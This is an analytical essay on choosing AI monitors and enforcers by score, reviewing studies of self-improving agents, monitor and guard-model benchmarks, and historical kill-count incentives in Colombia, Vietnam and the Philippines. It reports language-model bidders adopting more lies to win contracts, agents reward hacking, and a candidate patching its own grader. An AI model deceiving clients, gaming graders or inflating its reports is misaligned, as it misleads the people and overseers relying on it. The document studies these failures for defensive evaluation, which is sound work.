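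Other features may have helped. A trick that works on one task does little for an average over many tasks, and the fixed budget meant that no agent could win by spending more. The final agent also contains a reminder, inserted whenever it writes code, that it will be scored on hidden data and should prefer solutions that generalise. This reminder alone might have reduced reward hacking on the kernel tasks. If so, a team could add it to an agent by hand, without running any loop. Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites made the difference.

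The agents under test could not see the private data, but the rewriting agent read every earlier grade, and the loop compared about a hundred agents on the same tasks. This kind of reuse inflated scores in Hu and Tang's loops, so the final grade of 0.778 is probably somewhat too high. Srikanth and colleagues do not base their claims on that grade. They tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in selection, and the final agent did better than the starting one on all four. It clearly beat Weco's product on a set of programming contests (1,790 points against 1,511) and was level with it on a benchmark of machine learning research (19.9% against 19.6%).

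One accepted change deserves more suspicion than Srikanth and colleagues give it. The private scoring program for one task had a bug that made every test case fail if a single one did, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. They fairly point out that the system repaired the faulty evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch presumably also raised the agent's own grade, and it means a candidate's code could alter how the grader behaved. Selection by grade would just as readily favour a patch that inflated the grade. An enforcement team should run its scoring program where the variants' code cannot reach it, and have a person review any change to it.

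Selection also kept at least one rule that had no effect. The rule was meant to stop the final agent from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the agent's runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. Someone reading the code might mistake it for an important safeguard. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the evolved agents are hard to interpret and may contain leftovers from earlier rounds. That would be a serious drawback in an enforcer whose decisions people have to justify.

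### Agents that adapt to competition

Competition can also change agents when nobody selects among them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had information about its own limitations, but the client had only the bidders' claims. After a session, each bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

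When the researchers gave no guidance about honesty, the average win rate across six models rose from 6% to 37% after the rewrite, and the share of turns containing a false claim rose from 48% to 63%. Most of the dishonesty was there from the beginning, as the models had already told at least one falsehood in 88% of sessions. When the researchers told agents to look for honest strategies, some won at least as often, but those strategies carried over less well to new scenarios.

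Each agent changed its approach after analysing why it had lost, which is close to the adversarial mode of Goodhart's law. No agent was removed or copied, so this was not selection in a population, although the paper's title refers to evolution. Each agent also rewrote its approach only once, which cannot show that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals with other strategies cannot displace, as Ying and colleagues claim. They used GPT-4o both to play the client and to identify the lies, though they found that its judgments agreed closely with human ones.

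In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used training instead of selection. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, models trained further to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully. Unlike selection, such training can create behaviour that no existing variant had.

Both findings are relevant to enforcers that learn from their own results. Suppose a company runs several enforcers, tells each one how many catches it made, and lets each one revise its own instructions. The enforcers might then start to exaggerate their reports, even if the company never replaced any of them.

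### What separates loops that drift from loops that improve

The three selection experiments differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to credit any one feature with the results.

| | Hu and Tang, 16 items | Pilgrim and colleagues, token charge | Srikanth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measured | Accuracy | Cost only | Results on varied tasks |
| Test cases | Same every round | New every round | Same hidden data every round |
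| What candidates saw of the score | Nothing | Nothing | Public scores, but not the grade |
| Real performance | Rose on one task of three | Collapsed | Rose on four outside benchmarks |

In the token market, accuracy collapsed even though the agents had new problems every round and never saw a score. They could not memorise the test or aim at it, but the score left out accuracy. Hidden grading and fresh cases protect a good score from exploitation, but they cannot add something the owners forgot to measure. For an enforcer, the most obvious omission is the number of wrongful shutdowns.

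When the score covers what the owners want, the success of repeated selection depends largely on how big the real improvements are compared with the test's error. On TREC, the first rewrites were often so much better than the original that a test of just 16 items was enough to identify them. Once the instructions were competent, real improvements were rare and small, and the rewrites chosen using the same 16 items had mostly scored well by luck. AIDE² presumably reduced this error by averaging over many tasks and repeated runs, although Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance could still misdirect all later rounds.

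AIDE² started from a deliberately stripped-down version of an older Weco agent, whose grades were well below those of the company's current product. Some of its seven improvements may resemble the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, where almost any sensible change helps. When Srikanth and colleagues later started six further runs from the best agent of the first 50 steps, the runs ended with average grades of about 0.78, close to the original run's 0.778. A team whose enforcer is already good should expect less from such a loop than the headline result suggests, and use a longer test.

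A direct test of hidden grading would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could run the AIDE² loop several times with the private grade and several times with the public score, keep everything else the same, and compare reward hacking at the end. The same comparison would work for enforcers. One set of loops would select variants by raw flags, and the other by expert-checked decisions on cases the variants had never seen. The expert checks would probably cost more than the loops themselves.

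## Test results for AI monitors, guard models and critics

Published tests of monitoring tools already show which tool would be selected using raw flags and which using checked decisions. These studies compare tools or describe how a team developed one, but none is a selection experiment, so comparing the two methods of selection would take new experiments.

### The tool with the most flags

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that read a coding agent's actions one step at a time and raise an alarm if the agent does something unauthorized, such as copying out passwords or deleting a database. Language models wrote the test runs from 127 patterns of real incidents. The main results come from 216 runs, half of them with a violation, based on incidents that the developers had not used to build the monitors.

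One monitor, the pattern guard, searches each step for 847 text patterns linked to security problems. It flagged 86% of the runs with violations, but also 78% of the clean ones. The language model GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, flagged 95.4% of the runs with violations and 5.6% of the clean ones. In the same role, o4-mini flagged 88% and 0.9%. A hybrid that used the pattern guard for clear cases and GPT-4.1-mini for doubtful ones flagged 76% and 44%.

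The table applies these rates to 1,000 runs, of which 8.1% contain a violation. Felicia and colleagues chose that share for the larger StepShield test set as a cautious estimate and did not measure it in real use.

| Monitor | Correct flags | False positives | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern guard | 70 | 715 | 785 | 9% |
| Hybrid | 62 | 408 | 470 | 13% |
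| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 77 | 51 | 128 | 60% |
| o4-mini judge | 71 | 9 | 80 | 89% |

The GPT-4.1-mini judge has higher recall (the share of violations caught) and higher precision (the share of flags that are correct) than the pattern guard. But the pattern guard raises six times as many flags, so a team that chose by flag count would pick it instead.

GPT-4.1-mini has higher recall than o4-mini but lower precision. Per 1,000 runs, it catches six more violations and raises about 42 more false positives, so it is the better choice only if a false positive does less than a seventh of the harm that a catch prevents. The false-positive estimates come from only 108 clean runs, of which GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6 and o4-mini wrongly flagged 1. The real false-positive rate for o4-mini could be as high as 5%, in which case only about 61% of its flags would be correct.

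Recall can also include accidental catches. A tool that flagged 78% of all runs at random would catch 78% of violations, so the pattern guard's 86% is much less impressive than it sounds. Its alarms came on average five steps before the violation began, while the agent was still doing legitimate work. Stopping the run then would have prevented the violation, but only because the guard would stop most runs.

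Felicia and colleagues therefore counted how many alarms came at the first step of the violation or within the next three. Of the pattern guard's catches, 23% met this standard, about the same as for an alarm at a random step (24%). By this count, the pattern guard caught about 21 of the 108 violations in time, and each of the two judges caught 92. The GPT-4.1-mini judge no longer has higher recall than the o4-mini judge, which comes out ahead because it has fewer false positives.

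Another test comes closer to choosing among variants of one enforcer. Felicia and colleagues compared three sets of instructions for GPT-4.1-mini on a larger set of runs. A one-line question, "Is this step safe?", caught 52% of violations and wrongly flagged 44% of clean runs. Instructions with a list of violation types and examples caught 62% and wrongly flagged 36%, and asking the model to reason before it answered gave 64% and 35%. At a violation rate of 8.1%, the one-line question would raise about 448 flags per 1,000 runs, compared with 385 and 377 for the other two, so choosing the variant that raises the most flags would select the worst of the three.

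### How rare violations change the winner

Precision depends on how common violations are. If a share p of runs contain a violation, and a monitor flags a share r of those runs and a share f of the clean ones, its precision is

rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

The table shows the precision of three StepShield monitors at different violation rates.

| Runs with a violation | Pattern guard | GPT-4.1-mini judge | o4-mini judge |
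|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 8.1% | 9% | 60% | 89% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

Many tests contain equal numbers of good and bad cases, as in the first row. Such a test makes the two judges look almost equally precise. If only one run in 1,000 contains a violation, more than 90% of the flags from even the best of these monitors are wrong.

The violation rate can also change which monitor is the better choice. Suppose a false positive does as much harm as a catch does good. In 1,000 runs, half of which contain violations, the GPT-4.1-mini judge makes 449 more catches than false positives, and the o4-mini judge makes 435 more. If only 8.1% of the runs contain violations, the margin is 26 for GPT-4.1-mini and 63 for o4-mini. A team that chose by the balanced test would deploy GPT-4.1-mini, which is the worse judge at the lower violation rate.

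MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, ran into the problem of rare failures in practice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of its evaluators. Each uses a language model to check AI answers for a single kind of failure, such as a false claim or a badly handled safety issue. The evaluators send flags to human analysts but cannot block anything. The analysts decide whether the product needs to change.

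In six months, the company's evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. A second language model reviewed those failures and confirmed 6% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that false positives become the main fault of a mature monitoring system. As developers fix the product, real failures become rare, but the evaluators still flag some good answers. If one answer in 1,000 is bad and an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of the rest, analysts see about ten false positives for every real failure.

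In one of the company's worst episodes, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the share of answers the evaluator failed rose from 3% to 89% in one day. The team investigated and found that only the measurement had changed. A metric that counts flags would have scored the upgraded evaluator about 30 times higher.

To reduce false positives, the team chose a suitable judge model for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear or pervasive failures counted. It also had most evaluators judge each answer up to three, four or five times and raise a flag only if every verdict was "fail". With five independent runs that each wrongly failed a good answer 10% of the time, an evaluator would flag only one good answer in 100,000. But if each run caught a real failure 90% of the time, the evaluator would flag only 59% of real failures. Repeated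 runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

The team then chose configurations using nearly the opposite of a count metric. A configuration first had to catch severe failures in a set of 570 invented cases, and the most critical evaluators could not miss any. Among those that passed, the team preferred the one that flagged the fewest of 2,482 other test cases. Flags on those cases fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that reviewers confirmed rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

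Preferring few flags favours an evaluator that ignores all but the most blatant failures. Testing on the severe cases cannot detect this problem, because the team made them unmistakable. The number of confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43, which is some reassurance, although the team audited the two sets of flags by different methods. The 88 flags also come from the cases the team used to choose the configurations, so the evaluators will probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

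### Catching more usually means more false positives

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 AI answers. Half of the answers broke safety rules, followed a misleading hint or exploited a loophole in the task, and the other half were acceptable. Models that missed fewer bad answers tended to flag more acceptable ones, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates.

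With only 22 models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.78. Even at −0.54, one error rate accounts for only 29% of the variation in the other, so some monitors are better than others on both. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had some of the best combinations of the two error rates.

This pattern is a problem for count metrics. At a violation rate of 8.1%, clean runs outnumber violating runs by 11 to 1, so differences in flag counts come mostly from false positives. Under the earlier model of catches and false positives, if catch rates and false-positive rates varied equally among monitors and had a correlation of 0.54, choosing monitors by flag count would make outcomes worse whenever the harm from a false positive exceeded about a twentieth of the benefit of a catch.

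Changing the instructions can greatly affect both error rates. Yang and colleagues asked some of the models for a simple verdict, for a verdict with quotations as evidence, and for a simple verdict after a few labelled examples. Each cell gives the share of bad answers missed, then the share of good answers wrongly flagged.

| Model | Simple verdict | Verdict with evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
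| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 18%, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 22%, 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 11%, 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 30%, 29% |

Asking Gemini for evidence halved its misses but raised its false-positive rate by 22 percentage points. If 81 of 1,000 runs contained violations, Gemini would catch about six more of them and wrongly flag 202 more of the other runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that new instructions mainly trade one type of error for the other.

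Qwen3-14B is an exception, because asking it for evidence reduced both types of error. At a violation rate of 8.1%, a team that chose the version with more flags would still keep the simple verdict, which raises about 415 flags per 1,000 runs, compared with 396 for the version with evidence. On the balanced test, the same team would choose the version with evidence.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar cases

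A monitor's error rates may not carry over to cases unlike those its developers used. StepShield includes a second set of runs, based on the same incidents that the developers had drawn on when writing their patterns. On these runs, the pattern guard wrongly flagged 18.6% of clean runs and the GPT-4.1-mini judge wrongly flagged 36.4%, the reverse of their order on unseen incidents. A team that chose the monitor with the fewest false positives on these runs would have picked the pattern guard, which wrongly flagged 78% of clean runs on unseen incidents.

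Felicia and colleagues think the familiar clean runs were artificially easy for the pattern guard and artificially hard for the judge. This makes sense for the pattern guard, because the developers had fitted its patterns to those incidents. It is less convincing for the judge, which also caught far fewer violations on the familiar runs (62%) than on the unseen runs (95%). The unseen runs may have been easier for the judge overall. If the familiar runs are closer to real use, only about 13% of the judge's flags would be correct at a violation rate of 8.1%, compared with 60% if the unseen runs are closer.

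Test results can change even more on unfamiliar kinds of violation. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to recognise insecure code. On new examples of insecure code, its miss rate fell from 15% to 0.3% and its false-positive rate from 40% to 3%, but on code that exploited loopholes in a task, its miss rate rose from 43% to 90%. A team that tested only on insecure code would strongly prefer the trained version, even though it misses far more loophole cases.

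Developers may have trained their models on public benchmarks, which makes it harder to know which test cases are familiar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models, which screen requests before they reach a language model, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on the public prompts, with 91.0% correct. On the new prompts it scored only 33.8%, which placed it fifth among the nine models with separate results for the two sets.

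Part of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. The same guard, letting everything through, would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns of the table show estimates of how much harmful material each guard blocked, assuming it treated harmless prompts the same way in both sets.

| Guard model | Correct, public | Correct, new | Harmful prompts blocked, public | Harmful prompts blocked, new |
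|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B was about equally poor at blocking harmful prompts in both sets, so the mix explains nearly all of its 26-point drop. The mix explains almost none of the drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, which blocked a much smaller share of the new harmful prompts.

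Young suspects that some models had trained on the public prompts, but says the results cannot prove it. The new prompts were also less explicit and designed to find weaknesses, so they would have been harder even for a model that had never seen the public ones.

Choosing the best of the ten models accounts for very little of the gap. With 1,300 prompts, a score of 91% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the winner's curse among ten models would be at most about 1.2 points. But each developer may have tried many versions on the same public benchmarks before releasing one, and outsiders do not know how many, as with Chatbot Arena.

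For GuardNet, a small guard model from the company Quickium Technology, the number of versions is partly known. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report scores for eight versions on the same 50 invented cases. They used F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The final version's F1 score was 0.92 on those 50 cases and 0.714 on a separate public set of 200. With 50 cases, the score has a random error of roughly 0.05, so choosing the best of eight versions would inflate it by at most about 0.07, a third of the gap between the two scores. The team also adjusted the alarm threshold on the same 50 cases, which raised the final version's score from 0.77 to 0.92 and probably added to the inflation.

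The rest of the gap may have little to do with selection. A language model wrote the 50 cases, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reproduced well-known attacks that also appear in the training data. The two sets also seem to test somewhat different skills. The 200 cases are mostly direct requests, harmful or harmless, whereas GuardNet is mainly meant to detect attempts to override a model's instructions or safety rules.

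Even the lower score, 0.714, makes GuardNet look better than it is. Half of the 200 cases were harmful, so a guard that flagged every case would have scored 0.667. GuardNet reached 0.714 with a threshold that suited those 200 cases, and it still wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones. At the same threshold, if 8.1% of cases were violations, about one flag in eight would be correct.

Testing on a data source kept out of training gives a better idea of performance on unfamiliar cases. According to Neves and colleagues, Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that ordinary test sets inflated a common measure of detection by up to 8.4 points compared with this stricter method.

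### A bonus for every problem found

Developers sometimes reward quantity on purpose. In McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, researchers at OpenAI present CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 generation that writes critiques of computer code. It generates 28 critiques of a program in stages, starting with four short ones, keeping the two that a reward model scores highest, extending each in four ways and repeating the last two steps. It then submits the critique with the highest value of

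reward-model score + bonus × number of problems highlighted

McAleese and colleagues selected among critiques by one critic, using a score that included a bonus for the number of problems highlighted. They tried four sizes of bonus, which gave an average of two to five highlighted problems per critique. Larger bonuses produced more complete critiques, but also more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Similarly, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

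The count did not fully determine which critique was chosen, because the reward model had learned from human ratings that favoured accurate and concise critiques. A large enough bonus would outweigh the reward model's score. McAleese and colleagues say they did not know which balance would be best for the human reviewers using the critiques. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results contained fewer invented problems, for the same completeness, than any setting of the bonus could achieve alone.

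CriticGPT is from an older generation of models and worked on short programs. In the StepShield tests of monitors for coding agents, the newer GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini still showed a trade-off between catching violations and avoiding false positives, though with much lower error rates for both.

OpenAI's method of testing CriticGPT could also mislead an enforcement team that copied it. Contractors planted bugs in working code and tried to ensure that an existing AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. This produced subtle bugs, but it also made the test especially hard for the critic used to build it. If an enforcement team planted only violations that its current enforcer had missed, new variants would seem to improve on that enforcer more than they really did.

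### What an enforcement score needs

A team can combine these lessons by working out the earlier formula for true value (correct catches minus λ times false positives) per run:

value = p × c − λ × (1 − p) × f

Here p is the expected violation rate in real use, c is the share of violations with a verified, timely catch, and f is the false-positive rate. The team should measure c and f on cases its developers have not seen.

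With p at 8.1% and λ at 1, the o4-mini judge in StepShield scores about +60 per 1,000 runs and the GPT-4.1-mini judge about +18. The pattern guard, which raises the most flags, scores about −699. Having no monitor would score zero, so the owners would be better off with no monitor than with the pattern guard.

Existing labels can be wrong, so comparing flags with them is not enough to verify catches. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of such answers. Scoring against the original ratings would have counted all of those discoveries as false positives. Some AutoMonitor-Bench labels have a related weakness, since they treat an answer as acceptable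 because people preferred it to a worse one. Experts should therefore review a sample of disputed flags before the team ranks its variants.

The test doesn't have to contain violations at the real rate, because a team can measure c on a few hundred violations and f on a separate set of clean runs, then use the formula to weight them. It will usually need many more clean runs than violations. If 1% of real runs contain a violation and a variant catches 90% of them, its false-positive rate must be below about 0.9% for most of its flags to be correct. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 330 clean runs with no false positives. At the same catch rate, it takes about 3,300 if one run in 1,000 contains a violation. The clean runs should come from ordinary work and include the odd but legitimate actions that an enforcer is most likely to flag by mistake.

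Testing a monitor on new examples of familiar violations doesn't show whether it will catch unfamiliar types. The trained monitor that missed 90% of loophole exploits did extremely well on new examples of insecure code. The team should therefore keep at least one type of violation away from everyone who writes or trains the variants, and use it only in the test that chooses among them.

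## Armies and police judged by counts

Armies and police forces have often ranked human enforcers by raw counts, much as a careless team might rank AI monitors by how many flags they raise. This can go wrong in three ways. People may change what they do to earn rewards, for instance by killing a suspect they could have arrested. They may report things that never happened. Superiors may also promote those with the highest counts, putting more of the force under people who were already inclined to act against the innocent. Promotion is the most similar to choosing among finished AI variants, because it can change how the force behaves without changing any individual in it.

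### Colombia's false positives

In the 2000s, Colombian soldiers killed thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a Colombian court for crimes committed during the armed conflict, reported at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008 in its *Comunicado 019 de 2021* (2021). By November 2026 it had raised its total to 7,961 victims between 1990 and 2016, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). The total rose partly because the court had extended the years it covered and added new databases, as its president explained in Blu Radio's *Son 7.837 casos*.

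The killings rose after Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002, enlarged the army and increased the rewards for fighting guerrillas. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes a secret army directive of 2005 that set payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received them. It limited the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. Units did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and they could afterwards supply the intelligence that justified a killing. Soldiers also received informal rewards, including medals, promotions and leave. One soldier said that a kill earned his unit 15 days off, and that soldiers tried to "earn" leave as major holidays approached.

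Soldiers abducted people or lured them to remote places, shot them and put weapons on the bodies. They often chose petty criminals, homeless people or people with mental illness. Some of the staging was careless. Photographs showed one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another with a gun magazine inside his boot. In these cases the changed behaviour and the false report were parts of one plan, because the soldiers killed people in order to misreport their deaths.

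The table gives deaths per municipality per year. The figures come from a Jesuit research centre that collects press reports and accounts from local clergy.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed and reported as rebels | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Rebels killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Civilians as a share of both | 1.7% | 19% | 4% |

In the terms used for AI monitors, the precision of reported kills fell from about 98% to 81%. The true precision was probably much lower, because the study's data include about 1,100 civilian deaths for 2003–2008, less than a fifth of the court's figure for 2002–2008.

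Fewer rebels died in the years of strong rewards, partly because guerrillas had withdrawn to more remote areas. The court's president said in NTN24's *Las víctimas aumentaron cuando la actividad de las guerrillas y paramilitares disminuía* that in 2007 there were more than eight victims of false positives for every victim of acts of war by the FARC, the largest guerrilla group. Commanders who wanted a steady number of kills had fewer genuine ones to report. An AI enforcer that has to make a steady number of catches each month would have the same problem once the agents it watches behave better.

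### Colonels, generals and courts

The national rise could have had other causes, such as the collapse of peace talks. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared areas under officers who had more reason to want a high count with areas under officers who had less.

The Colombian army grew from about 160,000 soldiers in 2002 to about 430,000 by the end of the decade, and it did not have enough generals to lead all the new brigades. It put some brigades under colonels, who were still hoping for promotion to general, the hardest step in an officer's career. Several brigades passed back and forth between colonels and generals, and areas under colonels did not differ systematically from the rest in ways that would explain the results.

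In the study's model, an officer can put effort into killing guerrillas or into producing false positives. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how easily he can pass off a civilian as a guerrilla, and it is higher where courts are weak. If one kind of effort does not make the other harder or easier, his effort on false positives is

π × s × α ÷ c

where s is the strength of the rewards, π is how much he cares about them and c measures how costly that effort is to him. Colonels have a higher π than generals. The model also gives a way to tell deliberate killings from accidents. If all the civilian deaths were accidents in real operations, weak courts would encourage more real operations, because officers could count the accidents too. If the killings were deliberate, weak courts would raise civilian deaths without necessarily raising rebel deaths.

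The researchers estimated an equation of this form for 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010:

ln(1 + incidents) = β × (incentive period × share of brigades under colonels) + γ × (incentive period × weakness of courts) + other terms

The other terms remove lasting differences between municipalities and changes that affected the whole country, and let trends vary with local characteristics such as poverty and past violence. β therefore measures the extra rise in false positives under colonels compared with generals, which was 0.032, with a standard error of 0.016. In a municipality with few incidents, that means about 0.03 more false positives a year under colonels, compared with an average of 0.13 during the incentive period.

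The study also estimated how many people would have died from 2000 to 2010 if the rewards had stayed but one other thing had been different.

| Change | Civilians killed as false positives | Rebels killed |
|---|---|---|
| Generals lead every brigade | −6.1% | −2.0% |
| No municipality has complaints against court officials | −9.5% | +1.5% |

The effect of weak courts on rebel deaths was not distinguishable from zero, so stronger courts would have saved lives with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. This pattern fits deliberate killing better than accidents.

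Both effects are modest compared with the roughly tenfold national rise in civilian deaths. On average, weighted by population, colonels led only 22% of brigades during the incentive period, which limits how much replacing them could have achieved. The comparison also leaves out any effect the rewards had on colonels and generals alike. Generals were affected too. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP* (2026) reports that two retired generals acknowledged at a hearing in June 2026 that orders from above had set kill quotas. One said that superiors announced which unit was first and which second, and encouraged them to continue.

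The result for colonels is less secure than the result for courts. When the researchers allowed each municipality its own trend, the colonel estimate shrank by 30% to 50% and stayed statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. They say the estimates are not strictly causal. But the difference between colonels and generals vanished in 2009, after the government ended the rewards, even though colonels were leading more brigades than before. If colonels had simply been less experienced or worse at discipline, the difference should have remained.

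The rewards also seem to have damaged the courts. Complaints against court officials made up about 7% of all complaints against public servants. During the incentive period, this share rose by about 1.5 percentage points more in areas under colonels than elsewhere. The share was already moving differently in those areas in 2002, which makes the result doubtful, though that earlier difference disappears when the researchers drop outliers and the later one does not. Officers had a motive to weaken the courts, because weaker courts made false positives easier to pass off, and some officers reportedly obstructed investigations. Guerrilla attacks did not fall faster where the incentives were strongest.

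### Promotion, or the hope of it

The results for colonels show how officers behaved while they hoped for promotion, which is a response to a reward. Although the results concern promotion, they are not evidence of selection, which would be the effect of promoting some officers and passing over others.

An invented example separates the effect of rewards from the effect of promotions. Suppose 80 of 100 commanders are careful and cause 1 false positive a year each, while 20 are reckless and cause 6 each, for an average of 2. New rewards lead careful commanders to cause 2 and reckless ones 10, which raises the average to 3.6. Their superiors then promote by count until 40 of the 100 are reckless, and the average reaches 5.2. The rewards and the promotions each add 1.6 to the average.

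The two causes would also have different effects after the rewards ended. If every commander then returned to his old habits, the average would fall to 3, not the original 2, because twice as many commanders would be reckless as before.

In Colombia, civilian deaths fell after 2008 to 0.008 per municipality per year, below the level before the rewards began. The fall suggests that most of the earlier rise came from officers changing their behaviour, but it does not rule out selection. After the press reported in 2008 that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, the government dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. Reckless commanders may therefore have lost their posts or become afraid of prison.

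Some testimony describes people being promoted or removed based on kill counts. A colonel who confessed to 57 false positives said his commander wanted their brigade to rank first in rebels killed, and that those who missed their quotas had to leave or move elsewhere. After a general took over the brigade and investigated, reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year. In another case, a captain asked judges to investigate a general who, he said, had sought enough "statistics" as a colonel to win his promotion.

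The most prominent case is Mario Montoya, who commanded a brigade in 2002 and 2003 and led the army from 2006 to 2008. A leaked US embassy memo from 2009 suggested that the practice began in that brigade under his command. In November 2026 the court named him among the ten retired generals it considers most responsible for the spread of the killings, according to Infobae's *JEP señaló al general (r) Mario Montoya Uribe, excomandante del Ejército* (2026). Montoya has repeatedly refused to accept responsibility, and his case has gone to the court's investigation and prosecution unit. Even if the allegations are right, we could not use his career to separate the effects of selection from those of rewards. An army commander can put pressure on everyone below him, so promoting one such officer would also change how the others behave.

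Acemoglu and colleagues could not test for selection with their data. They knew where each false positive happened but not which brigade was responsible, and only 13 of the 158 commanders had led a brigade both as a colonel and as a general. Testing for selection would require each officer's record of false positives before the promotion decision. A study could check whether the army promoted officers with many false positives more often than colleagues with the same number of genuine kills, and whether those officers went on to cause more false positives in posts where the count no longer mattered.

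### The body count in Vietnam

With no territory to capture, US Army commanders in Vietnam also judged progress mainly by how many enemy fighters their units reported killing. Some counts came from infantry patrols after a fight, and others came from assessments of artillery fire and bombing. The American headquarters compiled the totals.

High body counts mattered for promotion. According to the historical accounts that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, many senior officers set "production quotas" for their units and compared them using tallies of credits and debits. Soldiers with confirmed kills could get three days at the beach, and other rewards included medals, extra beer and lighter duties. Some units counted any dead Vietnamese person as an enemy fighter. This practice could combine two of the causes, since soldiers who expected every body to count had less reason to avoid killing civilians,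 and the civilians they killed were then reported as enemy fighters.

Douglas Kinnard, a general who became a professor after the war, looked for evidence of how accurate the counts were. He sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, according to War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication. His obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), records his later statement that 61% had called the body count "grossly exaggerated". These opinions, given after an unsuccessful war, cannot show how large the exaggeration was, but they came from men who had supervised the counting and had little to gain by calling it false.

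One operation gives a more concrete reason for doubt. In Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division fought in the northern Mekong Delta. It claimed 10,899 enemy dead and captured 748 weapons, according to *A My Lai a Month*, an article on the operation. That is about one weapon for every 15 people reported killed, from an enemy known to be well armed. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* gives similar figures and notes that journalists later questioned the ratio and that some people alleged many civilian deaths. A soldier who had taken part wrote to the Army's chief of staff in 1970 that the division had committed the equivalent of a My Lai every month for more than a year. (At My Lai, in 1968, American troops killed more than 500 civilians.)

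The low ratio could be due to soldiers killing civilians, officers inventing deaths, or other fighters carrying weapons away before American troops arrived. Telling these explanations apart would require identifying the dead, or at least comparing reported deaths with bodies.

A War on the Rocks article disputes that the totals were badly wrong. It argues that American estimates were probably off by no more than 15% to 20%, given what is now known about North Vietnamese losses. It also argues that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more cautious than those of small patrols. Uncounted enemy deaths may also have offset some of the inflation.

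Promoting commanders by count is unsafe even when the army's total is accurate, because errors that cancel out in the total still affect how commanders rank. Suppose one brigade kills 140 enemy fighters but can confirm only 100, while another kills 80 and reports 120. The reported total of 220 is correct, but a general who promotes by count will choose the commander whose brigade killed fewer.

The evidence that commanders lost their posts for reporting too few enemy deaths is mostly anecdotal. Kinnard said he had overheard a colonel in line to command a brigade tell a senior general that the enemy was getting harder to find, and the general reply that brigade commanders were not hard to find. The general was threatening to choose commanders by their counts, but the threat alone could have persuaded the colonel to report more deaths. To measure the effect of selection, historians would have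 to show that the replaced commanders had been more honest or careful than their successors.

### Police paid for each killing

A police officer in the Philippines told Amnesty International, for a 2017 report that Acemoglu and colleagues quote, that headquarters secretly paid anti-drug units 8,000 to 15,000 pesos (about $160 to $300) for each person they killed, but nothing for arrests. According to the officer, the amount depended on the suspect's notoriety, and the unit shared the money.

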